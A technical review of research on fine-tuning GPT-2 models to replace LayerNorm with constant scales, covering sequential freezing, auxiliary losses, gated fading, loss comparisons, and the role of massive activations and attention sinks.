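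Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry in the input to one MLP controls whether a token develops massive activations. Even a small edit earlier in the network could therefore switch a token between an ordinary scale and an extreme one if it changes that entry.

### Do models use outliers to control the scale?

Large entries may help a model by increasing σ. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied entries that are unusually large at most tokens, which it calls residual sinks. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so of the two, only residual sinks could hold σ steady across ordinary positions.

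Suppose one entry has size a and the rest of the vector has length r. After RMSNorm, and before the learned gain, the rest has length

√d · r/√(r² + a²)

If the large entry a is 80 and the remaining entries have norm r = 60, normalization gives the remaining entries a norm of 60% of √d. Raising a to 144 lowers this to 38%. The large entry therefore affects how much all the others are scaled down, but it has little direct influence on the next layer because the learned gain then shrinks it. In one model, Qiu and colleagues found a gain as low as 0.004 for such an entry, while most gains were close to 1.

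They tested this idea by training 2-billion-parameter models with limits on the size of activations. A limit of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006, and a limit of 100 made training fail. In a model whose attention layers had learned gates, which largely remove massive activations, training still worked with a limit of 10, and the loss rose by 0.003. When they added a learned gate after each normalization layer, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss fell by 0.006. This suggests that being able to rescale their signals helps models, and that they produce outliers partly because they have no easier way to do it.

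Sun, Canziani and colleagues viewed outliers less favourably, since they could suppress massive activations without making predictions worse. The two studies' results differ most sharply on replacing normalization with a function that treats each entry separately. This did no harm in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiment but raised the loss by about 0.25 in Qiu and colleagues'. Learning rates may explain part of the difference, because Qiu and colleagues' baseline used a rate about 14 times as high, and their replacement model trained successfully only at a much lower rate.

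Neither study measured how much σ varies from token to token. If a residual sink reduces the other entries by the same factor everywhere, a constant scale can reproduce its effect. Even then, a cached scale can't show the effect of removing the component that writes the large entry. That component's direct contribution is almost zero after the learned gain, so the cached estimate would also be close to zero, even if removing the component made every other entry much larger.

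### Which positions to exclude

Qiu and colleagues found exceptions to the claim in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) that massive activations appear in every model examined so far. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 have them, but Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, has no prominent ones. Its largest activation is only 38.5. GPT-OSS has none at its real tokens because it gives each head a learned sink. All four models have residual sinks. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports stronger sinks and larger outliers in a newer architecture that lets layers select among the outputs of earlier ones.

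For GPT-2, it is therefore reasonable to treat the scale as steady after excluding position 0, end-of-text tokens and padding. For LLaMA2-7B, the exclusions must also include the first full stop or newline. No fixed list of positions works for Qwen reasoning models, because a token's scale can be ordinary in one layer and exceptional in the next.

A safer approach is to record σ for every token at every layer and look for values far above that layer's median. Wong and colleagues used a related test, flagging any token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's vector at the same layer. Leaving the flagged tokens out of the average gives a better constant for ordinary positions. But the model still processes those tokens, and if it divides them by the same constant, the error will spread through the attention sinks to the rest of the text.

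## Fixing the scale in GPT-2 Small by fine-tuning

The most direct way to test a constant scale is to fix the scale in a language model and measure how well the model still predicts text. Heimersheim, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did this in 2024 by fine-tuning the already trained GPT-2 Small until every normalization layer divided by a fixed number. Until then, the only available language transformers without normalization were tiny ones trained without it from the start, such as the four-layer TinyModel.

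### Freezing every layer at once

In the simplest version of the experiment, Heimersheim replaced σ with a constant in all the layers at once and then fine-tuned the model, but the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. A model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. The broken model did much worse than this because it gave high probabilities to the wrong tokens. Baroni and colleagues also report that removing every normalization at once permanently ruins the model.

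Neither experiment isolated the cause, but two explanations are plausible. One is that errors compound. In an ordinary GPT-2, a residual stream that is twice its usual length does little harm, because the next normalization layer computes a σ twice as large and outputs a vector of the usual length. With constant scales, nothing corrects the length, so the next layer receives an input that is twice as long as it should be. Its output is then likely to be too large as well, and its attention scores are four times too large. If each of GPT-2 Small's 24 attention and MLP layers made the error 20% larger, the stream would end up about 80 times too long. At 5% per layer, it would end up about three times too long.

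The other explanation concerns the final normalization, which ordinarily keeps the logits in their usual range however long the residual stream becomes. If it divides by a constant instead, any error in the stream's length also scales the logits. The loss on a token is at least the difference between the highest logit and the correct token's logit, so a stream ten times too long can turn a difference of 3 into a loss of at least 30.

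Training is unstable in this state, which can make it hard to repair the damage by fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues note that large differences in norm between positions can cause sudden spikes in the gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes each weight. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, still listed the causes of the instability as an open question.

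### The recipe

Heimersheim solved this by freezing the normalization one piece at a time and letting the model recover before freezing the next. He also made two copies of the normalization before each attention layer, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, so he could freeze them separately. This turned GPT-2 Small's 25 normalization steps into 37.

Heimersheim took the constants from 16 OpenWebText prompts. For each layer, he averaged σ over all tokens except the first in each prompt. He averaged σ over the 16 first tokens separately to get a second, larger constant, because the first token's norm is much higher than the others'. End-of-text tokens also have large norms, so at the value inputs he divided them by the first-token constant too. That constant can't have matched them exactly, and he later suggested computing a separate average for them.

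Sixteen prompts is a small sample, but the constant only has to be close enough that switching to it doesn't break the model, because the learned gain γ continued to change during fine-tuning. Once σ is a constant σ̄, only the ratio γ/σ̄ affects the output, so training can correct an average that is 5% too high by raising γ by 5%.

Of five released runs, v1 to v5, the best was v4, which followed this schedule:

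| Stage | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0–200 |
| Freeze the MLP inputs, one block every 20 steps | 200–420 |
| Freeze the query and key inputs, one block every 20 steps | 440–660 |
| Freeze the value inputs, one block every 30 steps | 680–1,010 |
| Freeze the final normalization | 1,040 |
| Withdraw the special constant for end-of-text tokens | 1,060 |
| Withdraw the special constant for first tokens | 1,160 |
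| End of run | 1,200 |

Each step used 491,520 tokens of OpenWebText, so a run of about 1,000 steps used roughly 500 million tokens and took about two hours on a single A100 GPU. The last two withdrawals are important because the model still treated first tokens differently until step 1,160. After that, each layer divided every token by the same number, and the model had only 40 more steps, or about 20 million tokens, to adjust.

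Most of the switches made the loss jump, typically from about 3.0 to 3.5 and occasionally to about 5. The loss usually returned to between 3.0 and 3.1 within 10 to 100 steps. Some runs recovered from a loss of around 20. Whichever type of normalization Heimersheim froze first tended to cause a large jump, while freezing later types sometimes had a barely noticeable effect. He guessed that the model has to learn one thing to stop relying on σ, after which the rest is easy, but he didn't identify it. Baroni and colleagues also saw their largest jumps at the MLP inputs, which came first in their schedule too.

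The order within a type seemed to matter little, since freezing the MLP inputs from the first block to the last or from the last to the first gave similar final losses. Freezing the final normalization before everything else worked badly, and the loss had fallen only to 3.138 after 400 steps. That trial also skipped the initial ordinary fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference.

According to Apollo Research's *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, the released model file still contains LayerNorm blocks so that standard software can load it, but it sets ε to 10¹² instead of the usual tiny value. The scale √(variance + 10¹²) is then almost exactly one million for any realistic vector, and in all but the final layer a gain of one million cancels it. Users of TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, have to set ε again after loading the model because the library overwrites it.

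The team that later extended the method to larger models found a bug in the original training code, which did not apply the first-token constant correctly. After the team fixed it, freezing went more smoothly, but removing the first-token constant at the end almost always caused a jump in the loss from which the model never recovered. The bug may have helped the original runs by exposing the model to the ordinary constant at position 0 earlier than intended, though this is speculation. The bug doesn't affect the published losses, since the finished models use one constant per layer for every token, but it makes the success of the original runs poor evidence for the first-token step as Heimersheim described it.

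### Why the value path was the hardest

Heimersheim found the value inputs more sensitive than the query and key inputs, and he managed to freeze them only after adding the special constant for end-of-text tokens. The other inputs never needed it. The formula for attention suggests a reason. Leaving gains and biases aside, a head's output at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · W_V xⱼ/σⱼ

where xⱼ is the centred stream vector at position j, W_V is the head's value matrix, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1.

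A wrong scale in the queries or keys changes the attention weights, possibly by a lot, but the weights still add up to 1, so the output remains an average of value vectors of normal length. A wrong scale in the values multiplies token j's contribution by σⱼ/σ̄, which has no upper limit, at every later position that attends to j. In an MLP, the same mistake initially affects only the token's own position.

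Suppose an end-of-text token has a σ seven times the constant, its correctly scaled value vector has length 1, and a head gives it half the attention. The token should then contribute a vector of length 0.5. An error in the queries or keys could at most double this, by moving all the attention to that token. Dividing the token's value input by the constant instead of its own σ would raise the contribution to 3.5.

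Later experience with the method fits this explanation. Baroni and colleagues found that gradients exploded most often while freezing the value inputs. In some runs, they could freeze the MLP inputs, or the query and key inputs, in every block at once, but the value inputs always needed gaps between blocks.

### What the constant scale cost

Heimersheim compared the finished models with the original GPT-2 Small and with vanilla fine-tuned models, which had the same kind of extra training on OpenWebText but kept their normalization layers. He tested all of them on a separate part of OpenWebText, on The Pile, and on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a short passage.

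| Model | OpenWebText loss | The Pile loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Vanilla, 1,000 steps | 2.989 | 2.880 | 29.82% |
| Vanilla, 2,000 steps | 2.978 | 2.905 | 29.64% |
| Vanilla, 1,200 steps* | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| LN-free v1, 850 steps | 3.130 | 3.057 | 29.17% |
| LN-free v2, 1,000 steps | 3.014 | 2.926 | 29.54% |
| LN-free v3, 2,450 steps | 3.010 | 2.931 | 29.39% |
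| LN-free v4, 1,200 steps* | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |
| LN-free v5, 1,100 steps* | 3.006 | 2.930 | 29.52% |

*These runs used a learning rate that rose at the start and then gradually fell. The others kept it constant.

On OpenWebText, v4's loss was 0.095 lower than the original model's, but the original had no extra training on this text. Compared with the vanilla model trained on the same learning-rate schedule, which reached 2.966, the constant scale raised the loss by 0.034. On The Pile, v4's loss was higher than both baselines', by 0.044 and 0.050.

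The differences between runs are almost as large as the effect itself. On OpenWebText, the four gradual runs finished with a loss 0.025 to 0.040 nats above their closest controls. On The Pile, the range was 0.026 to 0.080 nats, and v5, which froze every piece at a different step and so avoided the largest jumps, did worst. Heimersheim published no repeats of the same schedule with different random seeds. The constant scale probably raised GPT-2 Small's loss by a few hundredths of a nat, and perhaps by more on text unlike its fine-tuning data.

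Heimersheim noticed this larger penalty on The Pile and wondered whether removing normalization hurts generalization. He left the question open, partly because the removal also brought the model's losses on the two datasets closer together. He was also puzzled that the loss in v4 and v5 began to rise near the end of training, long after the normalization was removed.

The HellaSwag scores add little evidence because the difference between them is no larger than the sampling error. The vanilla model scored 30.0% and v4 scored 29.5%, while random guessing gives 25%. The test has about 10,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of roughly half a percentage point. (The paper's text gives the 30.0% as the original model's score, but the original scored 29.56%, almost the same as v4.) Heimersheim also compared two short stories from v2 with two from the original and saw no notable difference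 in quality; both models rambled.

Heimersheim estimated, from another researcher's graphs, that v4's gap of 0.05 on The Pile was roughly equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. Its smaller gap on OpenWebText would correspond to a smaller reduction. He did not expect anyone to remove normalization from a production model if doing so worsened performance that much.

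### How gradual the change has to be

The first run, v1, complicates the claim that freezing everything at once breaks the model. At step 50, Heimersheim froze 36 of the 37 pieces together, covering every MLP, query, key and value input in all twelve blocks. He removed the special constants at step 200 and froze the final normalization at step 300. The model did not break, but its loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1 afterwards. It finished at 3.130, worse than the untouched GPT-2 Small and 0.141 above the 1,000-step control.

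So a model can partly recover from losing 24 of its 25 normalization layers at once. v1 kept the final normalization, which fits the idea that a working scale there limits the damage. But v1 also kept separate constants for exceptional tokens, and Heimersheim doesn't say whether the attempts that failed completely did the same, so either the final normalization or the separate constants could explain v1's partial recovery.

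Kanavalau and colleagues later showed that the layers need not go one by one if each goes smoothly. Heimersheim had suggested something similar, mixing σ with the constant and slowly shifting the balance, but had explored it only briefly. Kanavalau and colleagues replaced each LayerNorm with a blend:

g · γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ (x − μ) + β

The gate g falls gradually from 1, which gives ordinary LayerNorm, to 0, which leaves a fixed multiplier c and a second learned gain γ̃. One gate controls all the layers, so they lose their computed scales together. A penalty also keeps σ before the final normalization near a fixed target.

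With all 25 normalization layers faded out this way, GPT-2 Small reached a loss of 3.069 on OpenWebText. Baroni and colleagues' piece-by-piece version reached 3.080 under a similar training schedule, and their vanilla model reached 3.013. A difference of 0.011 between single runs is too small to show that fading is better. But the run does show that the layers can be removed together if they are faded out gradually, which suggests that the main problem is switching them off abruptly.

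Sequential freezing has also worked on a modified architecture. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applied it to a model of GPT-2's size with a different attention function and MLP nonlinearity. Replacing all 25 normalizations raised the loss by only 0.009. This figure probably understates how much the replacement itself raises the loss, because the baseline is the model before the run's 1.3 billion tokens of extra training.

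### A nearby model and the original

Heimersheim argued that because the LN-free models perform so well, normalization probably isn't important for language modelling, and the common practice of linearizing it in ordinary GPT-2 "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". He added in a footnote that the model without fine-tuning "absolutely does not work" when linearized, but he took the model's ability to adjust fairly easily as a good sign.

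The main claim and the footnote are about different models. Write L(w, σ) for the loss of a model with weights w and computed scales, and L(w, σ̄) for the loss with the same weights and constant scales. Let w be the original weights and w′ the fine-tuned ones. The experiment found that

L(w′, σ̄) = 3.000

which is close to the 2.966 of the vanilla fine-tuned model. This means that a nearby model can do without σ. For the original model to ignore σ, L(w, σ̄) would have to be close to L(w, σ), which is 3.095. According to the footnote, it is nowhere near.

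The jumps during fine-tuning show the same dependence on a smaller scale. Just after a switch, the weights haven't yet adapted, so the jump measures how much they relied on the piece that Heimersheim had just frozen. A rise from 3.0 to 3.5 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.6. The fact that 50 million tokens of training can undo the damage tells us that the dependence is easy to replace, but it was still there. (Some of it may come from exceptional tokens alone, since the constant for end-of-text tokens was a poor match.)

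Fine-tuning also changed the model's internals beyond the first token. Baroni and colleagues found that the LN-free models are overconfident and that neurons which had regulated confidence through the final scale no longer have any effect. They recommend caution in using an LN-free model as a stand-in for the original because the "similarity is not exact". Heimersheim said he didn't know whether findings would carry over between the two models, but he was hopeful because sparse autoencoders trained on a base model often work on its chat-tuned version.

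This uncertainty matters less for his main purpose. He wanted a capable language model that researchers could understand completely, and it didn't have to be the original GPT-2 Small. The LN-free version is a real language model whose components add up linearly before the unembedding, so findings about it are valuable even if they don't apply to the original.

The inference about existing research has a further problem, because most of the research it is meant to support uses cached scales. Caching leaves the unmodified run unchanged, so the breakdown of an untuned model with constant scales is no evidence against it. The fine-tuned model's success supports caching only weakly. If GPT-2 depended on σ for some essential computation, removing σ should have raised the loss by more than a few hundredths of a nat. But the error from caching depends on how much σ changes when a researcher modifies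 a component, and an LN-free model can't be used to measure that because it doesn't compute σ.

In ordinary models, σ does respond to such changes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* finds that when a component is disabled, the change in σ alone may account for 30% of the self-repair of that component's direct effect on the output.

In 2025, Baroni and colleagues wrote that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". They have since narrowed this claim in the abstract of *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, which says that normalization is not essential for comparable performance "in these models", meaning the GPT-2 family after fine-tuning.

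## Removing the scale from larger models

In a forum post, Baroni and colleagues report that Heimersheim's original method worked on GPT-2 Small and Medium, but that gradients exploded in Large and XL, which have 36 and 48 blocks. The team, which included Heimersheim, got all four sizes to run on constant scales by changing how they chose each constant and adding a training loss term that penalizes variation in σ.

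### Choosing the constant at the last moment

The original method calculated the constants before fine-tuning began. A constant can be out of date by the time it replaces σ, because σ drifts as the weights change and each removal alters the vectors that later layers receive. The XL schedule doesn't freeze the final normalization until step 722. If σ there had fallen by a fifth since the start, switching to the old constant would make every vector 20% too short, in addition to any error from variation between tokens.

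Baroni and colleagues found that training sometimes failed as gradients grew over several steps and sometimes collapsed in a single step. They believe both failures came from a mismatch between the constant and the actual σ, so they began recomputing the average σ on every batch and freezing it only at removal.

For the larger models, this average was itself unreliable. The whole batch didn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the team processed it in pieces, which for XL held only 18 sequences each. Using the average from a single piece made training unstable, presumably because some pieces held unrepresentative text. The solution was an exponential moving average, which moves only part of the way towards each new value:

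m ← (1 − α)·m + α·σ_avg

Here σ_avg is the latest average, m is the running estimate, and α is a small number. If α is 0.1, a piece whose average is 50% too high raises the estimate by only 5%. Baroni and colleagues used this running estimate for Large and XL, but not for Small and Medium, whose batches were large enough without it.

The constant is an average over every token in the batch, with no separate value for first tokens or end-of-text tokens. This avoids removing a separate first-token constant at the end, a step that had ruined earlier runs. But the first token's vector has the wrong length as soon as the constant replaces σ, unless its σ has already moved closer to the other tokens' values.

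### A penalty on variation

The auxiliary loss pushes σ in that direction. Baroni and colleagues added the following term to the cross-entropy loss during fine-tuning:

L_aux = λ · E[(σ − σ̂)²]

The average E runs over all tokens in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target σ̂ is the average σ of the tokens, excluding those in position 0 and end-of-text tokens, but the penalty still counts how far the excluded tokens are from the target. The team applied the penalty only at the final normalization, because every token's residual stream passes through it.

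If σ̄ is the average over all tokens, the penalty splits into two parts:

E[(σ − σ̂)²] = Var(σ) + (σ̄ − σ̂)²

A few exceptional tokens barely change the average, so the second part is usually small. The rest is roughly λ·σ̄²·CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation. Training with this term therefore directly reduces the spread that makes a constant scale inaccurate.

Even one token per sequence can noticeably raise the training loss. Suppose σ is 15 at every token of a 1,024-token sequence except the first, where it is 30. The average squared deviation is then 15²/1,024, or about 0.22. With λ at 0.1, the value for Small and Medium, this adds 0.022 to the loss, about as much as some of the loss differences between finished models. λ was 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL.

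The penalty fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, and the loss curves had fewer spikes than before. An earlier protocol without the penalty worked on Small but did not scale to the larger models. Even with both changes, removal remained unreliable. The team had to retune the learning rate for the larger models and sometimes resumed a failed run from a saved checkpoint.

### Losses at four sizes

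Baroni and colleagues compared each LN-free model with the original GPT-2 and with a vanilla model that they fine-tuned for the same number of steps, without the penalty or any removals. The table gives the models' losses on OpenWebText and on The Pile-filtered, a version of The Pile that excludes sequences containing certain unfamiliar tokens. The last two columns show the LN-free model's loss minus each baseline's loss.

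| Model and text | Original | Vanilla | LN-free | Against original | Against vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenWebText | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | −0.0209 | +0.0671 |
| Medium, OpenWebText | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | −0.0503 | +0.0252 |
| Large, OpenWebText | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | −0.0239 | +0.0144 |
| XL, OpenWebText | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | −0.0515 | +0.0253 |
| Small, Pile-filtered | 2.7899 | 2.8112 | 2.8757 | +0.0858 | +0.0645 |
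| Medium, Pile-filtered | 2.5390 | 2.5724 | 2.6352 | +0.0962 | +0.0628 |
| Large, Pile-filtered | 2.4347 | 2.5074 | 2.5159 | +0.0812 | +0.0085 |
| XL, Pile-filtered | 2.3739 | 2.3821 | 2.3992 | +0.0253 | +0.0171 |

The measured effect of a constant scale depends on the baseline. Fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves a model on that text and makes it slightly worse on The Pile, with or without normalization, so the last column is the better measure of how much the constant scale hurts performance.

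The published differences are easy to misread. In the paper, the number in brackets beside each LN-free loss is the difference from the better of the two baselines, which is the vanilla model on OpenWebText and the original model on The Pile-filtered. In the forum post, Baroni and colleagues put the bracketed numbers for The Pile-filtered next to the vanilla losses. The row for Large therefore lists 2.5074 for the vanilla model, 2.5159 for the LN-free model and a difference of +0.0812, although those two losses differ by only 0.0085. This mismatch doesn't affect the paper's headline figure of +0.03 for XL, because the difference is 0.0253 both from the vanilla model on OpenWebText and from the original on The Pile-filtered.

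Compared with the vanilla models, removal raised the loss less in Large and XL than in Small on both sets of text. Size may not be the reason, since the learning rate and length of training also differed and each figure comes from one run. But on this text there's no sign that the increase in loss from a constant scale grows with model size, up to 1.5 billion parameters. For XL, the increase of 0.025 on OpenWebText is a little over a sixth of the difference in loss between vanilla Large and vanilla XL.

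Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed about the same, so they concluded that normalization brings a small, lasting benefit. Heimersheim's result slightly complicates this conclusion, because his 1,000-step run of GPT-2 Small finished only 0.025 above its control on OpenWebText, compared with 0.067 for Baroni and colleagues' 300-step run. The two runs used different schedules, so run length may not explain the difference.

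The paper also reports that the data needed for removal grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Small used about 157 million tokens, and XL, with roughly 12 times as many parameters, used about 413 million, or 2.6 times as many. These totals understate the growth in data needed for removal, because Small trained for another 196 steps after its last removal and XL for only 78. Up to the last removal, Small used about 55 million tokens and XL about 373 million, a nearly sevenfold increase that is still smaller than the increase in parameters. But the team chose the schedules by hand, and they say in the forum post that they didn't gather enough data to be confident in a scaling law.

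### The failure on unfamiliar text

On the unfiltered Pile, the LN-free XL has an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original XL and 2.47 for the vanilla one. A model that guessed uniformly among all tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

Almost all of this comes from three of the 10,000 test sequences: a US court ruling about health insurance regulations, some Go code from a Bitcoin program, and a C++ file for detecting collisions between objects. Each has about 1,024 tokens, so they must average more than 400,000 nats per token to raise the overall mean to 130. The worst single token reached about 5 million. Baroni and colleagues found that the median loss per token was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, and that the range covering 99.9% of tokens reached 48.6, compared with 43.0 for the original.

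In each sequence, the first loss above 50 came immediately after a newline, at a form feed (an old page-break character), a tab or a second newline. OpenWebText, the only text the team used for fine-tuning, contains no form feeds or tabs. In the Go file, the loss recovered after the first tab, then jumped to about 600,000 at the brackets after a function name. Most later tokens had losses in the tens or hundreds of thousands. One plausible reason the loss didn't recover again is that later tokens attend to the damaged ones and take in their oversized value vectors.

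Baroni and colleagues attribute these severe failures to specific tokens and combinations of tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. An unfamiliar token alone isn't enough to cause one. The fine-tuning data had no tabs, and tabs appear more than 4 million times in a million sequences of The Pile, yet only three sequences in 10,000 failed this badly. The vanilla XL was also fine-tuned without tabs, so the missing tokens cause such failures only when the scale is constant.

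A loss of 600,000 means the model's highest logit is about 600,000 above the correct token's. With constant scales, nothing limits the length of the final vector, so errors can compound from layer to layer. If each of XL's 96 attention and MLP layers made the stream 12% longer than it should be, the final vector would be more than 50,000 times too long.

The Pile-filtered excludes every sequence from The Pile that contains a token not found in OpenWebText. XL's score of 2.3992 on this set shows that the model works well on text similar to its fine-tuning data. But the filter probably removes a lot of code, and it removes the failing cases by design.

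The larger penalty that Heimersheim noticed on The Pile also appears at other model sizes. On the unfiltered text, the losses of the LN-free Medium and Large are 0.083 and 0.127 above those of their vanilla controls, compared with 0.063 and 0.009 on the filtered text. Small shows the opposite pattern, with a gap of 0.034 on the unfiltered text and 0.065 on the filtered text. Unusual sequences seem to distort the average losses of ordinary models as well, since the original Large has a slightly higher loss than the original Medium on the unfiltered Pile.

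So one constant per layer can fit nearly every token of familiar text but fail badly on a new kind of document. Cached scales avoid this risk on an unmodified run.

### What happens to the first token

The vectors in LN-free models adapt to the constant scale. Baroni and colleagues found that in the LN-free GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector has a length of about 300 to 500 at every layer, similar to the vectors at other positions, instead of jumping to 3,600.

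The auxiliary loss encourages this change but can't fully explain it. The loss acts only at the final normalization, and in GPT-2 the first token's norm has already dropped most of the way back by then. It therefore puts little direct pressure on the middle layers, where the norm is largest. The same change also appeared in runs without the loss. The constant scale alone creates strong pressure for the change, because it would otherwise make the first token's vector about seven times too long.

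Evening out the first token may be the one thing that Heimersheim suspected the model has to learn before it can stop relying on σ, since doing so would make every later switch easier. But this is a guess, and other changes to the weights could have the same effect.

Attention to the first token changed much less than the token's norm did. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. The drop is larger than the sampling error, since the 95% confidence intervals (53.1% to 58.1% and 42.0% to 48.5%) do not overlap.

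If sinks depended on the large norm, most of them should have disappeared. In an ordinary model, the large norm helps create a sink by raising σ, but a constant scale doesn't change with the norm. The team concluded from the remaining sinks that the models have another way of favouring the first position, but didn't identify it. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for position 0 to whichever token is there, and heads could use this vector to recognise the position.

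### Why success doesn't show that the variation was harmless

Models with a constant σ work almost as well as the originals, but this doesn't show that the variation in the originals was harmless, because fine-tuning changed that variation before the final loss was measured. In the original GPT-2 Medium, a single constant would misstate the first token's scale by a factor of about seven in the middle layers, whereas in the LN-free version it is roughly right. The increase of 0.025 in Medium's loss on OpenWebText therefore measures the effect of a constant in a model that has learned to keep σ even, and is very little evidence of what the effect would be in the original.

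The auxiliary loss makes the argument even more circular, because it trains the model to satisfy the assumption being tested. The vanilla models had neither the penalty nor the constants, so the controls can't separate the effect of evening out σ from the effect of no longer computing it. Each could account for part of the gap between the LN-free and vanilla models.

A third set of models could separate them. Researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 with the penalty, keep its normalization layers, and record how much the spread of σ falls. They could then switch to constant scales without further training. If the loss barely changed, the remaining variation would be harmless in those weights. They could also make the same switch with the original weights, using separate constants for the first token and end-of-text tokens, to measure how much of that model's breakdown comes from ordinary positions.

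The models can do without the variation in scale after retraining. Removing it raised the loss on familiar text by less than 0.07 nats, which limits how important it could have been in the original models. The attention sinks that survive suggest that the models have substitutes for the first token's very large norm.

### Fading out every layer together

The gated method of Kanavalau and colleagues also lets the model adapt, but without sudden switches. As in their GPT-2 Small run, a shared gate g blends each layer's ordinary normalization with a fixed multiplier c and a second learned gain γ̃. At first, g stays at 1 and the model trains normally while running averages are kept to set c. The method then fixes c, copies γ into γ̃, and lowers g to 0 along a cosine curve. Training continues to update both gains, and once g reaches 0, γ̃ and c fold into the next layer's weights.

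For a first token whose σ is 7.2 times the usual value, an abrupt switch to the constant makes the vector 7.2 times its proper length. With fading, the blended vector is only 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 1.62 times its proper length when g is 0.9, so training can adjust the weights while the error is still moderate.

The constant c is the least-squares multiplier, this time with the learned gain included:

c = E[ |γ ⊙ x|²/σ ] / E[ |γ ⊙ x|² ]

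This is an average of 1/σ that weights each token by the squared length of its vector after the gain, so exceptional tokens count for much more than they would in a plain average. For example, if all the gains are 1 and σ is 1 at every token of a 1,024-token sequence except the first, the result depends heavily on the first token's σ. If it is 7.2, c is about 0.96 and ordinary vectors are 4% too short. If it is 35, roughly the value implied by the activations in LLaMA2-13B, c drops to 0.47 and ordinary vectors are less than half their proper length. Small gains on the huge entries would reduce this effect, and γ̃ can correct it during training. Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to such outliers as an open question.

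Their penalty on σ before the final normalization has the same form as the auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues, but its target stays fixed once the gate starts to fall. Baroni and colleagues recompute the target from each batch, which keeps σ similar across tokens but allows it to drift for all of them together. The fixed target also prevents this shared drift, which matters because training tends to inflate the logits once the final normalization is gone.

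Kanavalau and colleagues fine-tuned all four GPT-2 models with the hyperparameters of the earlier study. In one version they kept the final normalization layer, and in the other they faded out every normalization layer. The table compares their losses with the earlier results.

| Model and text | Vanilla | LN-free, one piece at a time | Gated, final normalization kept | Gated, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
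| Small, OpenWebText | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 3.0584 | 3.0685 |
| Medium, OpenWebText | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.7550 | 2.7715 |
| Large, OpenWebText | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 2.6277 | 2.6230 |
| XL, OpenWebText | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.5144 | 2.5305 |
| Small, The Pile | 2.8511 | 2.8852 | 2.8381 | 2.8326 |
| Medium, The Pile | 2.5752 | 2.6579 | 2.5937 | 2.6248 |
| Large, The Pile | 2.6233 | 2.7504 | 2.7860 | 2.6539 |
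| XL, The Pile | 2.4673 | 130.2197 | 2.5303 | 2.6504 |

With every normalization layer removed, the gated version has the lower loss on OpenWebText for Small and Large, and the piecewise version does for Medium and XL. The gated XL model's loss is 0.051 higher than the vanilla model's, about twice the gap for the piecewise model. Still, the single schedule for all layers works up to 1.5 billion parameters.

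The largest difference is on The Pile. The gated XL without any normalization scores 2.65, which is 0.18 above the vanilla model but far below 130, so a constant scale doesn't have to fail on that text. The fixed target may have helped, or the gradual change may have left the model with weights that amplify errors less. It could also be luck, since the earlier result depended on three sequences. Keeping the final normalization doesn't guarantee a small penalty either. In Large, the version that kept it scored 2.79 on The Pile, worse than both versions without it.

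Kanavalau and colleagues also tested the method on eight-layer models with 1 to 30 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories. The models used ordinary RMSNorm for the first 5% of training, and then the gate fell to 0 over the rest. The loss ended 0.7% to 1.5% higher than in models with full normalization when the final normalization was kept, and 0.8% to 1.8% higher when all normalization was removed. These increases were 0.009 to 0.039 nats, and they were smallest in the largest model.

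Unlike the GPT-2 comparisons, these results come from six random seeds per configuration, although the averages leave out one unusually bad run. The gap was larger than the variation between seeds at every size, so the constant scale does make performance slightly worse here. The circularity is also stronger than in GPT-2, because these models spent most of their training with a fading σ and a penalty on its spread, and so had little opportunity to depend on it. Their success shows that a small model can learn to do without σ, but not how much a normally trained model relies on it.

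Folding the constants into the weights made the 30-million-parameter model generate text 15% to 18% faster on an H100 GPU. Engineers therefore have a reason besides interpretability to be interested in removing the scale.

### Beyond GPT-2

There is still little evidence from other models. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, but ran out of time to finish. They expected other families to be fairly easy to support, though larger models would need training across several GPUs. The slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* at ICLR 2026 listed an evaluation on standard benchmarks and included the question of whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". This wording suggests that the method had worked on at least one Pythia model by then, but all the losses above are for GPT-2.

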